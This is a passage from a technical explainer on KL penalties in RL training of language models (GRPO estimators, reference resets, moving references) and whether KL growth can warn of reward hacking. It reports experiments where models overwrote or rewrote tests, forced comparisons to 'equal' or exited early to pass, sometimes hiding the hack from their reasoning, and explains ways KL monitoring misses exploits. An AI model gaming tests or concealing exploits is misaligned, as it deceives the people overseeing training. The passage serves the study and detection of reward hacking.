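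More elaborate controllers could hide even more of the KL growth. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, points to work by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that applied PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controllers to penalties in reinforcement learning. A PID controller responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. With a fixed KL target, the error changes at the KL growth rate divided by the target, so the derivative term would directly counteract the signal the alarm relies on.

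### PPO's original adaptive rule

The name "adaptive KL" also refers to an older rule that controls a different quantity. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) penalized the policy's update KL, not its distance from the reference. They halved β when the update KL fell below the target divided by 1.5 and doubled it when the update KL rose above 1.5 times the target. This rule can therefore halve or double β in one update, while the later controller takes 35.

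"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested the adaptive KL penalty on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The penalty averaged 0.74 with its best KL target, while the better-known version of PPO, which clips probability ratios, averaged 0.82.

As the steady-drift example showed, small updates can add up to a large KL level, so this rule doesn't hold the policy near its reference. The rule is also unlikely to react to an exploit. When an exploit's log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, the exploit adds at most about 0.00125 nats per response to the update KL, even when it adds 0.115 nats per step to the KL level. That is below the targets in the robotics experiments, which ranged from 0.003 to 0.03 nats. An engineer who finds "adaptive KL" in a configuration file therefore needs to check which divergence it controls before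 interpreting the KL curve.

### Coefficients that follow a schedule

β can also change according to a timetable, regardless of what KL does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OThink-MR1*, used a schedule when training models to answer questions about images with GRPO. They describe β as starting small and increasing, but their formula starts at the midpoint between the minimum and maximum, falls to the minimum over the first 30% of training, and then rises to the maximum. The range was 0.04 to 0.1 for counting objects and 0 to 0.02 for geometry. On geometry, the smaller of their two models reached 34.35% accuracy with the schedule and 30.24% with the best constant β.

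Under the simplified relation KL = 1/(2β²), the counting schedule would triple the optimal KL during the first 30% of training, as β fell from 0.07 to 0.04. It would then reduce the optimal KL by 84% as β rose to 0.1. The actual change would depend on how closely the policy tracked the optimum, but the schedule clearly makes false alarms more likely early on and late exploits harder to see. Unlike a controller, a schedule doesn't react to the exploit, so β can't serve as a second signal of it. However, the engineer knows the schedule in advance and can compare the curve with clean runs that used the same schedule.

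### Penalties in recent training

A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent runs from collapsing, either. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied asynchronous training, in which older versions of the policy generate some of the responses used for an update. Training corrects for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the version that generated it. A few very large weights can then dominate the update. For example, if one response in a batch of 64 has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the batch is only as informative as about 2.6 equally weighted responses.

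In their runs, this effective sample size collapsed first, then KL spiked and reward and accuracy fell sharply. They plotted the KL between the policy that wrote the responses and the policy being trained, not the KL from the reference. An engineer who confused the two could easily mistake this instability for reward hacking.

Huang and colleagues then added a penalty on divergence from the reference, with β = 0.001, to a run in which responses could come from a policy up to 12 updates old. The run still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty. This is weak evidence against stronger penalties, because at this β a divergence of 100 nats subtracts only 0.1 from the one-point reward for a correct answer. The run was also a stress test, on hardware known to worsen the mismatch between the policy generating responses and the policy being trained.

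Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. According to Lambert, most current recipes use a small constant β or no KL penalty, and Hugging Face has removed the adaptive controller from its training library.

This trend should make KL curves easier to interpret, because a run without a penalty has no coefficient to distort them, but it may also leave fewer curves to read. Lambert notes that the recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, don't include a reference policy. To use a KL alarm on such a run, an engineer would have to keep a copy of the starting model and use extra computation to score the policy's responses with it.

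## How GRPO estimates and applies KL

Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the penalty to the training loss instead. It also estimates KL with a different formula and rescales the rewards within each group of responses. These choices can produce a KL spike when there is no exploit, and they can make KL fall while the policy hacks in nearly every response.

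### The objective

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, often about eight, and compares their rewards. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, give a standard version of the algorithm. Leaving out PPO's limit on the size of updates, it maximises the average over responses of

(1/L_i) · Σ over tokens t of [ ρ_t · A_i − β · KL_t ],

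where L_i is the number of tokens in the response, and ρ_t is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. KL_t estimates the divergence from the reference at that token.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the older arrangement, in which each token has its own KL deduction and the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response. GRPO keeps the KL penalty out of the advantage, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the penalty. Suppose 1% of responses earn one point and the rest earn nothing. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so GRPO multiplies the differences in reward by ten but doesn't change the penalty. Relative to the reward, the penalty is then ten times weaker than the β in the configuration file suggests.

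### Two estimates of KL

The exact KL at one position is a sum over the whole vocabulary, which Zhang and Ba put at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens for modern models. Storing all those probabilities takes a lot of memory, so most training code estimates KL from the sampled token alone. Let r = π_ref/π be the reference's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Two common estimates, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

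k1 = log(π/π_ref) = −log r

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

The KL is by definition the average of k1 over tokens sampled from the policy. k3 has the same average because its extra part, r − 1, averages zero, since the mean of r is Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1. Both are therefore unbiased estimates of the KL's value if the samples come from the current policy. k3 is also never negative.

In the earlier example, the reference gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.5 each. For "yes", k1 is −0.588 and k3 is 0.212. For "no", k1 is 1.609 and k3 is 0.809. Both estimators average 0.511 nats, the exact KL, but k3 varies much less from one sample to the next, which is why practitioners often prefer it.

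### How one rare token can cause a spike

k3 loses this advantage when the policy has nearly abandoned a token that the reference likes. Suppose π = 0.001 and π_ref = 0.5. Then r is 500, and k3 is 500 − 1 − 6.2 = 493. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, one such sample adds 0.05 nats to the mean. If the mean was 0.01 nats per token, it jumps to about 0.06 for a single step.

A token that the policy has newly adopted has a much smaller effect. With π = 0.9 and π_ref = 0.001, k3 is only about 5.8, so it would take 85 such tokens to match the one rare sample. In a batch of 25 responses with 400 tokens each, that is more than three per response. A one-step spike in k3 may therefore come from a single rare sample of old behaviour rather than a new exploit.

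The same asymmetry makes k3 underestimate the KL on most samples. Suppose the reference gives two tokens equal probability and the policy gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The exact KL is 0.685 nats. k3 is 0.19 for the first token, which is sampled 99.9% of the time, and 493 for the second. k1 is 0.69 for the first and −6.2 for the second, so k3's standard deviation is about 70 times k1's.

Comparing k1 and k3 helps identify the cause of a spike. The rare sample raises the mean of k3 by 0.05 nats but lowers the mean of k1 by 0.0006. A newly adopted token raises both means, because its k1 is 6.8 and its k3 is 5.8.

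Zhang and Ba propose a less noisy estimate that computes the exact KL terms for the most probable tokens (32 in their main experiments) and samples one more token to represent the rest. If the abandoned token is among those 32, it contributes 0.001 · log(0.001/0.5) = −0.006 nats at every visit to that position, so the spike disappears. They developed it to improve training and don't test it as a monitor.

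### Stale samples and response length

k1 and k3 are both biased if an older version of the policy generated the responses, which happens whenever training makes several updates from one batch. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, the older policy gave them 0.8 and 0.2, and the current policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The exact KL of the current policy from the reference is 0.368 nats. On the older policy's samples, k3 averages 0.593 and k1 averages 0.148.

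k3 is too high here because the old samples contain too many of the tokens that the policy is abandoning. The error grows with the speed of the change, so stale samples can exaggerate an acceleration in k3. Multiplying each estimate by ρ_t removes the error. According to Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, GRPO leaves this correction out of its KL term.

The measured KL also depends on how the software averages over tokens. Zhang and Ba averaged within each response first in their mathematics experiments, but averaged over all tokens in the batch for tasks with a search engine. Suppose half of the responses are honest and 900 tokens long, while the other half are 100 tokens long and contain one exploit token that adds 5.8 nats. Every token also has 0.002 nats of ordinary drift. Averaging within responses first gives 0.031 nats. Averaging over all tokens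 gives only 0.0078 nats, because 90% of the tokens come from honest responses.

Either average can also change while the divergence per response stays the same. If an exploit contributes 5.8 nats and responses shrink from 400 tokens to 100, its contribution to the average rises from 0.0145 to 0.058 nats. A policy that hard-codes answers and stops writing out its reasoning could produce this rise. If a policy hacks by padding its answers, the extra tokens shrink the exploit's contribution instead.

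### The gradient of a different divergence

An unbiased estimate of KL can still have the wrong gradient. KL is an average over tokens sampled from the policy, so changing the policy's parameters changes both the estimate for each token and how often each token appears. When GRPO differentiates k3 in the loss, it treats the sampled tokens as fixed and accounts only for the change in each token's estimate.

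Let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the parameters. For k1 the average gradient is

Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. For k3 it is

Σ π (1 − r) ∇log π = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref || π).

Using k1 in the loss adds noise but doesn't pull the policy towards the reference. k3 does pull it back, but along the gradient of the KL with the two distributions swapped. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call k3's regularising effect "completely incidental". Multiplying the r − 1 part of k3 by any number leaves the KL estimate unbiased but multiplies the pull by the same number.

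The pull toward the reference changes as an exploit spreads. In the two-way exploit model, a single token determines whether a response uses the exploit, and the reference chooses that token with probability p0 = 1%. Let p be the policy's probability of choosing it, and let z and z0 be the log-odds of p and p0. Before multiplying by β, the intended KL pulls z back toward z0 with a force of p(1 − p)(z − z0), while k3 pulls with a force of p − p0.

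| Share of responses that exploit | Pull from the intended KL | Average pull from k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.98 |

GRPO's penalty is about half as strong as intended while the exploit spreads, and more than ten times as strong as intended once nearly every response uses it. When 99% of responses exploit, almost all of the penalty's effect comes from the 1% that don't, each of which has an r of 99. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on a batch without any of those responses.

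Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with fresh samples for each update. Of the four settings, only k1 in the reward has the correct gradient for the whole response. It was stable and gave better results than the settings with biased gradients. k3 in the loss was also stable. k1 in the loss caused instability at several values of β, although on average it should have had no effect.

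k3 in the reward led to collapse. In the two-way example, its pull equals the first column of forces minus the second. At 99% the result is negative, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. This could explain the collapse, and it would also make KL accelerate without any hacking.

Researchers disagree about whether the full gradient is desirable. It includes each token's effect on the divergence of all later tokens, which GRPO's token-level penalty omits. Tang and Munos treat the omission as an error, while Zhang and Ba prefer the omission for long chains of reasoning. In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, GRPO averaged 31.2% across seven question-answering datasets, compared with 10.6% for WARP, which penalizes the whole response. WARP differs from GRPO in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Shah and colleagues limited responses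 to 1,024 tokens, which may explain why the full gradient worked well for them.

The practical problem for the alarm is that you can't tell from the log which gradient the run used. Zhang and Ba give a corrected version of k3 that has exactly the same value but the right gradient for each token's KL. The logs of two runs could therefore contain the same quantity under the same name, even though the runs' penalties pull the policy with very different strength.

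### Group normalisation and the take-off of an exploit

Suppose an exploit earns one point and every other response earns nothing. In a large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The expected push on the exploit's log-odds is

p(1 − p) without dividing by the standard deviation, and

p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)) with it.

At p = 0.01, the push is 0.0995 instead of 0.0099, which is ten times as large. At p = 0.5, it is only twice as large. The second formula is the pace that Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO. Without the division, an exploit would take 5.5 times as long to spread from 1% to 50% of responses at the same learning rate.

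Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards speeds up KL growth by the same factor as growth in the exploit's log-odds. When 5% of responses use the exploit, the division makes the exploit's contribution to the KL growth rate 4.6 times larger. This should make the rise in KL easier to see in the log, but it also gives the engineer less time to react.

The tenfold figure holds only for large groups. In a group of eight responses, an exploit with a probability of 1% is absent 92% of the time, and the group then contributes no push toward it. When one response does exploit, its advantage is √7 = 2.6, compared with 9.9 in the formula for large groups. Averaged over all groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation makes the push about three times larger.

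The boost also depends on how often other responses earn the reward. If half of the responses earn it, mostly by solving the problem, the standard deviation is 0.5 and a successful hack has an advantage of 1. The push on a 1% exploit is then about 0.01, the same as on the unsolved problem without normalisation. Exploits should therefore grow fastest on problems that the policy can't otherwise solve. Some versions of GRPO avoid the boost. Dr. GRPO, for example, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

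Under a constant β, the stronger push and k3's different pull together change where the exploit settles. The first column of results repeats the penalised optimum from the earlier example, and the others give the point where the push equals β times k3's pull.

| β | KL deducted from the reward | k3 in the loss, no division | k3 in the loss, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 51% | 80% |
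| 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% | 99% |

With β = 0.5, the older penalty limits the exploit to 7% of responses, while GRPO lets it reach 80%. These figures again assume large groups; in groups of eight, the 96% in the middle row falls to about 92%. An engineer who copies β from an older recipe into GRPO should expect much weaker protection against a rare exploit, and a larger rise in KL if the policy finds one.

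### When every response scores the same

If all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the KL term remains. Before an exploit takes off, this normally happens on problems the policy never solves. It keeps the policy from changing on those problems, except through training on others, so a later take-off is easier to see.

The same thing happens at the other end, when 99% of responses exploit and 92% of groups of eight contain only exploits. The remaining groups contain a failure, whose strongly negative advantage maintains the exploit. Once the exploit always passes, habits such as checking answers no longer affect the reward, and the penalty pulls them back towards the reference. If the policy had learned to check its answers in 90% of responses, compared with 1% under the reference, a fall to 10% would lower KL by about 3.7 nats.

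KL can therefore fall just after hacking saturates, partly because the policy is losing skills it had learned legitimately. An engineer might mistake this fall for a recovery. KL would also fall after a legitimate skill saturates, so the fall doesn't prove hacking either.

How fast KL falls depends on β and the optimiser. With plain gradient descent and Zhang and Ba's β of 0.001, the effect of the KL penalty would probably be too weak to notice in most runs. But they used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so it could turn the weak KL gradient into steps of ordinary size once the larger reward gradients have faded.

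The fall would be faster if the penalty were part of the reward before normalisation. In a group with equal scores, rewards would then differ only in their KL deductions. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel β, so even a tiny penalty would produce advantages of the usual size.

### Runs without a penalty

With β = 0, GRPO does not need a reference policy. If an engineer saves memory by not loading one, the log contains no KL level.

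*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as recent models trained without a KL penalty. As of 2026, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use KL from a reference policy, according to Lambert. Ackermann and colleagues write that the recipes that drop the penalty mainly use rewards computed by a program. If so, the KL log is most likely to be missing where discrete exploits, such as overwritten tests, are a concern.

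Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models that kept a KL penalty, but Lambert says the model's recipe has no reference policy. Both could be right if the penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the responses, which would make it an update KL rather than a KL level.

Dropping the penalty may also affect stability. Zhang and Ba found they needed a small β to prevent collapse when training all of a model's weights, but a β of the same size was not enough in Huang and colleagues' stress test. Without a penalty, instability may make KL accelerate more often, which could set off false alarms for hacking.

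### References that training replaces

Some runs keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which resets the KL to zero. In the steady run from the earlier example, where KL is 0.0001 t², resetting the reference every 200 steps makes the measured KL repeatedly climb to 4 nats and drop to zero. After 600 steps, the three peaks add up to 12 nats, but the policy is 36 nats from its starting point.

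Resetting the reference while an exploit is spreading removes much of the remaining signal. Suppose the initial reference exploits in 1% of responses, and the reset comes when the policy does so in 29%. As the exploit takes over, KL then rises by only ln(1/0.29) = 1.2 nats, compared with another 3.9 nats without the reset. If the reset comes after the exploit has taken over, the new reference hacks too, and the penalty discourages the policy from stopping.

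Ackermann and colleagues show what repeated resets do to the penalised optimum. If the policy reaches its optimum before each reset, the k-th round ends at the policy that a single run would reach with β/k. In the two-way model with β = 0.5 and an exploit worth one point, the rounds end as follows:

| Round | Share of responses that exploit | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the starting model (nats) |
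|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

The logged KL never exceeds 0.42 nats at the end of a round. It falls to 0.12 nats in the fourth round, even though the exploit spreads from 80% to 97% of responses. The derivation assumes that the loss uses the intended KL, but the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues use an estimate, so the derivation describes their runs only approximately.

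In those experiments, resets often improved the true reward. The policies summarised Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. Most runs replaced the reference policy every 200 steps. The table gives the share of summaries that the 8-billion-parameter model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
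| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A weaker penalty alone didn't reproduce this. One Pythia run used resets with β = 0.3, and another used a fixed reference with β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps their proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. Lowering β in stages also helped, but less than resets did. Resets worked less well on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where they beat an ordinary KL penalty for only one of three model sizes.

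Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the size of the gradient. In each round, the gradient spiked while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the proxy reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. The policy therefore probably moves fastest just after each reset. This is a problem for an alarm based on KL growth, because KL would accelerate from zero at the start of every round in both healthy and hacked runs.

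In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed resets for reasoning models, triggered when the reward stagnated. This timing could further weaken the alarm, because a successful exploit also makes the reward level off. The reset may come just after the exploit has become dominant, and the log would then restart from a reference policy that already uses it.

### References that follow the policy

Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. At each update of the average,

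new reference weights = η · old reference weights + (1 − η) · policy weights,

so a larger η makes the reference follow more slowly. The moving average improved GRPO's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%, which gives engineers a reason to adopt it that has nothing to do with monitoring.

Their analysis assumes that the gradient and the Fisher matrix change extremely slowly. The policy then pulls ahead of the reference until the gap between their weights stops growing. With a weak penalty, the gap is v/(1 − η), where v is the policy's movement per step. By the same quadratic approximation as before, KL settles at

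KL ≈ ½ vᵀFv / (1 − η)².

A policy that drifts at a steady speed therefore has a constant KL, which depends on that speed and not on how far the policy has travelled. In the steady run, where KL from a fixed reference is 0.0001 t², a reference with η = 0.99 that updates every step would keep KL at about 1 nat. If the policy doubled its speed in the same direction, KL would climb to 4 nats. The moving reference removes the false alarms that steady drift causes with a fixed reference, at least after the first few hundred steps.

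The frequency of updates matters as much as η. Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99 but update the reference only every 10 steps, so it trails the policy by up to about 1,000 steps. After 200 steps of the same run, KL would be about 3.3 nats, compared with 4 nats from a fixed reference. KL would still accelerate at first, and many runs would end before it levelled off.

A moving reference also makes slow exploits very hard to see. Suppose again that the reference has η = 0.99 and updates every step, and that its log-odds follow the policy's in the same way as its weights. If the exploit's log-odds rise by 0.1 per step from a starting share of 1%, KL is about 1.2 nats when half of the responses exploit, compared with 1.6 from a fixed reference. At 0.005 per step, roughly the pace of CHERRL's rigid-format run, the reference stays so close to the policy that KL is only 0.03 nats at the same point.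 When either exploit saturates and the policy stops moving, the reference catches up and KL returns to zero.

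## What recorded training runs show

According to the two-way model, KL should accelerate for a few dozen steps as an exploit spreads. Testing this requires training runs with KL recorded at every step and the onset of hacking labelled. Counting false alarms also requires comparable runs in which the policy had nothing to exploit.

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that tests KL growth or acceleration against labelled onsets of reward hacking, though one may exist. Such a test needs both a KL record and a labelled onset, and most published runs supply only one of them. CHERRL and SimHack date the onset of hacking but don't test KL as a predictor of it. Gao and colleagues tracked KL together with the gold reward, but their policies overoptimised gradually, so there was no discrete exploit to detect.

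The table lists six more sets of runs. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and SWE-bench is a collection of real bugs from software projects.

| Runs | Model and algorithm | β | Hacking | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, March 2026 | Four models, 7 to 120 billion parameters, DAPO | 0 to 0.1 | Learned in most runs | Logged, but no values given |
| Contest problems, June 2026 | Olmo 32B and Qwen 32B, DAPO | 0 and 0.02 | Learned with and without the penalty | KL term about 2–3% of the loss at β = 0.02 |
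| LeetCode problems | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Not stated | Onset at about steps 80–100 | Not reported |
| Search agent | 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO variants | Not stated | Accuracy had fallen by step 1,000 | No values given |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 0 | None described; entropy collapsed by step 30 | "Spiked", but no value given |
| Coding agent | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not stated | None described; reward collapsed | KL term rose to 150 times its initial level |

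The only large KL movement with numbers attached comes from a run that collapsed, with no sign of hacking.

### Coding exploits with and without a KL penalty

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes runs at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with logs of both hacking and KL. The models wrote programs for contest problems with three planted loopholes. A program could make every comparison come out as "equal", exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report. Passing the tests earned 4 points and using the right format for reasoning earned 1. In the main experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them.

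Golechha and colleagues trained four models with KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and each model learned to hack at two or more of these values. In a wider sweep with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, which went up to β = 0.1, lower values generally led to faster hacking. These runs are good evidence that models can learn to hack despite a small KL penalty. The published plots show how often the models hacked and how often their reasoning mentioned it, but not KL, so they don't show whether KL grew faster as hacking spread.

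UK AISI's June 2026 follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*, used problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time, so hacking was almost the only way to earn the larger reward. The Olmo model learned to hack in three runs with a penalty and three without, and a Qwen model did so in one run of each kind.

This is unsurprising under the two-way model. With β = 0.02 and k3 in the loss, when half of the responses exploit, the penalty discourages the exploit only about 2% as strongly as the reward encourages it, and the penalty is relatively weaker before that. The exploit's share of responses would settle above 99.9%. UK AISI found that the KL term contributed roughly 2–3% of the total loss, which is similarly small, though it is a different quantity.

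The two-way model doesn't explain why a lower β made hacking faster in the earlier sweep. One possible reason is that a real KL penalty acts on every token of a long response, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with the exploit. The penalty may therefore make the policy less likely to try anything unusual. UK AISI cites a 2025 result by Vassoyan and colleagues that a KL contribution of just 1% of the loss can restrict exploration. If the penalty mainly delays discovery of the exploit, KL should still accelerate once the exploit starts to spread.

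The penalty also changed the reasoning text. Models trained with it more often hacked without mentioning the hack, and KL on the reasoning tokens was much lower in one such run than in a run that rewarded honest reasoning. Reasoning often fills most of a response, so if the exploit changes only the code, averaging KL over all tokens again dilutes the signal that the alarm relies on.

Golechha and colleagues also skipped updates for groups in which every response earned the same reward. In standard GRPO, only the KL penalty contributes to the update from such groups, which could make KL fall after hacking saturates. An engineer shouldn't expect the same fall with this training code.

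In some of the longer runs by Golechha and colleagues, the policy learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and it then learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The researchers have no explanation for this. Such runs would be a hard test for any alarm. During the collapse, KL could fall if the policy moved back towards its reference, or jump if its responses turned into nonsense. If it jumped, one run might contain two accelerations caused by hacking and a third caused by the collapse.

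These experiments could provide the missing test. Golechha and colleagues trained baselines in the same way but with the loopholes closed, and measuring false alarms requires such baselines. UK AISI has released the checkpoints and responses from the follow-up, so anyone could recover the KL level by scoring the responses with both a checkpoint and the starting model. The main limitation would be checkpoint spacing. If the checkpoints are 50 steps apart, an acceleration that lasts 30 steps could fall between two of them.

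A stronger penalty had a clearer benefit in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), which used PPO and a learned reward model. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the policy's responses. This result and Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty made no measurable difference to the gold reward at a given KL can both be true, because a stronger penalty leaves the policy at a lower KL after the same number of steps. That helps if the policy would otherwise have gone past its best point.

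The same experiments suggest another cause of sudden KL growth. One reward function rose slowly at first, then steeply, then leveled off. Policies trained on it improved slowly early in training and hacked late. When a policy reaches the steep part of such a function, small improvements earn much more reward, and KL would probably accelerate whether or not the improvements were genuine.

### The LeetCode runs

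*Steering RL Training*, a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, shows a much clearer onset of hacking. It trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, with the loophole that lets a program define its own run_tests(). A run counted as hacked once hacking responses outnumbered correct ones in a training step. Every run without a countermeasure met this criterion, typically after 80 to 100 steps.

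The write-up describes the training settings in some detail but mentions neither a KL coefficient nor a KL curve. The hacking rates still put a floor under KL. Before training, the model overwrote the test function in 0.09% of its responses. Afterwards it did so in about 93%, made up of 79% that were hacks and 14% that also solved the problem. By the two-way formula, a change from 0.09% to 93% requires at least

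0.93 · ln(0.93/0.0009) + 0.07 · ln(0.07/0.9991) = 6.45 − 0.19 = 6.3 nats per response.

This growth of 6.3 nats would be concentrated around the takeover, where it should be visible in a log of KL per response. If it were spread evenly over 200 steps, it would add about 0.03 nats per step, which is no more than ordinary drift in the earlier example. The growth would be much smaller in a log of KL per token. For the longest responses, which had 1,536 tokens, all 6.3 nats would come to 0.004 nats per token.

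KL can't distinguish the 79% from the 14%, because the model overwrites the tests in both. In some runs, correct responses that also overwrote the tests later gave way to plain hacks, as the model stopped solving problems it no longer needed to solve. This shift is the most harmful part of the process, but KL may barely rise. For example, if the reference solves 20% of the problems and the policy's share of correct responses falls from 20% to 15%, the drop adds only 0.008 nats of divergence.

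One countermeasure in these experiments was a perfect monitor that removed every hacking response from the training data. Hacking rose from about zero to only 0.9%, but the model tried to overwrite the tests more and more often. A KL alarm might go off in such a run even though there is almost no hacking. Whether that is a false alarm or a useful early warning depends on whether the monitor can be trusted to keep working.

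With a weaker monitor, the opposite sometimes happened. In one run the monitor discarded more than half the responses, so the few hacks it missed dominated each update. *Steering RL Training* reports that hacking can break out within a few steps under these conditions. KL would then accelerate sharply, but an engineer would have very little time to respond.

### Where the 30 to 100 steps come from

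Verma's claim that most failed runs give 30 to 100 steps of warning comes from practical experience, and the book reports many runs in detail. But in the chapter that makes the claim, Verma doesn't say how many runs it is based on or give a separate lead time for KL. Verma calls the thresholds in that chapter "starting points, not universals", and it seems right to treat the 30 to 100 steps the same way.

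The book's tables of failures list the steps at which symptoms usually appear in a run, such as 50 to 150 for repetition hacking and 100 to 300 for reference drift. These ranges are not lead times, because they don't give the time between a rise in KL and the damage. Verma classes both failures as observed in the book's own experiments or confirmed by measurement, but names no run for either one and gives no KL values.

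The recommended remedy for repetition hacking is a KL coefficient of at least 0.005. That advice probably doesn't apply to coding exploits, because Golechha and colleagues' models mostly learned to hack with coefficients of 0.005 and 0.02.

The runs that Verma describes individually only partly fit the claim. In the first SWE-bench run, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps. Verma writes that the drop was visible 30 steps before the failure was obvious from the reward, which matches the low end of the claimed range. But the warning came from entropy, and the run failed because the policy stopped exploring, not because it hacked the reward.

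A later run on the same task collapsed at around steps 18 to 22, too early for even 30 steps of warning. Verma's catalogue uses this run as its example of "late collapse", which it places between steps 80 and 200. This mismatch is a reason to treat the catalogue's step ranges as rough estimates.

The book's main example of reward hacking is a search agent, a model that answers questions by looking things up. Its reward added a score for the correct answer to several scores for good behaviour, such as supporting the answer with retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches. The agent could collect the behaviour scores without being right. Verma writes that reward and accuracy parted at step 1302, but the accompanying table points to an earlier onset:

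| Training step | Training score | Exact answers on held-out questions | Verma's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Real improvement |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Hacking |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Responses too long and cut off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Bad | Collapse despite a doubled length limit |

Accuracy had already dropped by about 7 percentage points at step 1,000. Step 1,302 is better described as the point where the training score collapsed, after at least 300 steps of hacking. A warning 30 to 100 steps before the collapse, between steps 1,202 and 1,272, would have saved some computing time, but the policy had been getting worse for at least 200 steps by then.

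The table omits the number of test questions, so the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% may be larger or smaller than it appears. Verma found elsewhere that small tests had given the project misleading scores. One score of 66.7%, from about 36 questions, was far above the 44.0% from a later 500-question test of the same family of runs.

Verma reports no KL values for this run. If the exploit spread slowly between steps 500 and 1,000, KL might have given no useful signal. An exploit that adds 5 nats over 500 steps adds an average of 0.01 nats per step, a third of the average for hacking in the LeetCode runs if the KL it added were spread over the whole run. Testing accuracy separately every 100 steps or so would have been a much better safeguard.

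### KL jumps without reward hacking

The first SWE-bench run also shows that a KL spike isn't always a sign of hacking. KL spiked as the model's entropy collapsed and its responses became identical and shrank to about four tokens each. This kind of collapse can take a policy extremely far from its reference. If the reference would write a particular four-token response once in a million attempts, a policy that always writes it has a KL of 13.8 nats. That is about 3.5 nats per token, so KL averaged over tokens would also jump enormously.

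*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a similar collapse and, unusually, gives numbers for the KL term. The coding agent, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on 449 tasks for 29 steps. The table compares averages over the first five steps with averages over the last five.

| Measure | First five steps | Last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| KL term of the loss | 0.0046 | 0.130 |
| Agreement between the generating and training software | 0.995 | 0.970 |

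The KL term grew 28-fold on this comparison and peaked at 150 times its initial level, so an alarm on KL growth would have gone off. But the held-out reward fell from 0.230 to 0.014, and the agent ended up failing nearly every task. The training reward fell too, which rules out the usual kind of hacking, because a successful hack raises the proxy reward.

Cause and effect are less clear. Once every response in a group fails, the reward no longer changes the policy, and the penalty should start to move it back toward the reference model. The reward signal disappeared completely at only two of the last three steps, so KL had little time to fall. Some of the rise may also have come from the k3 estimate, which can spike because of a few rare tokens.

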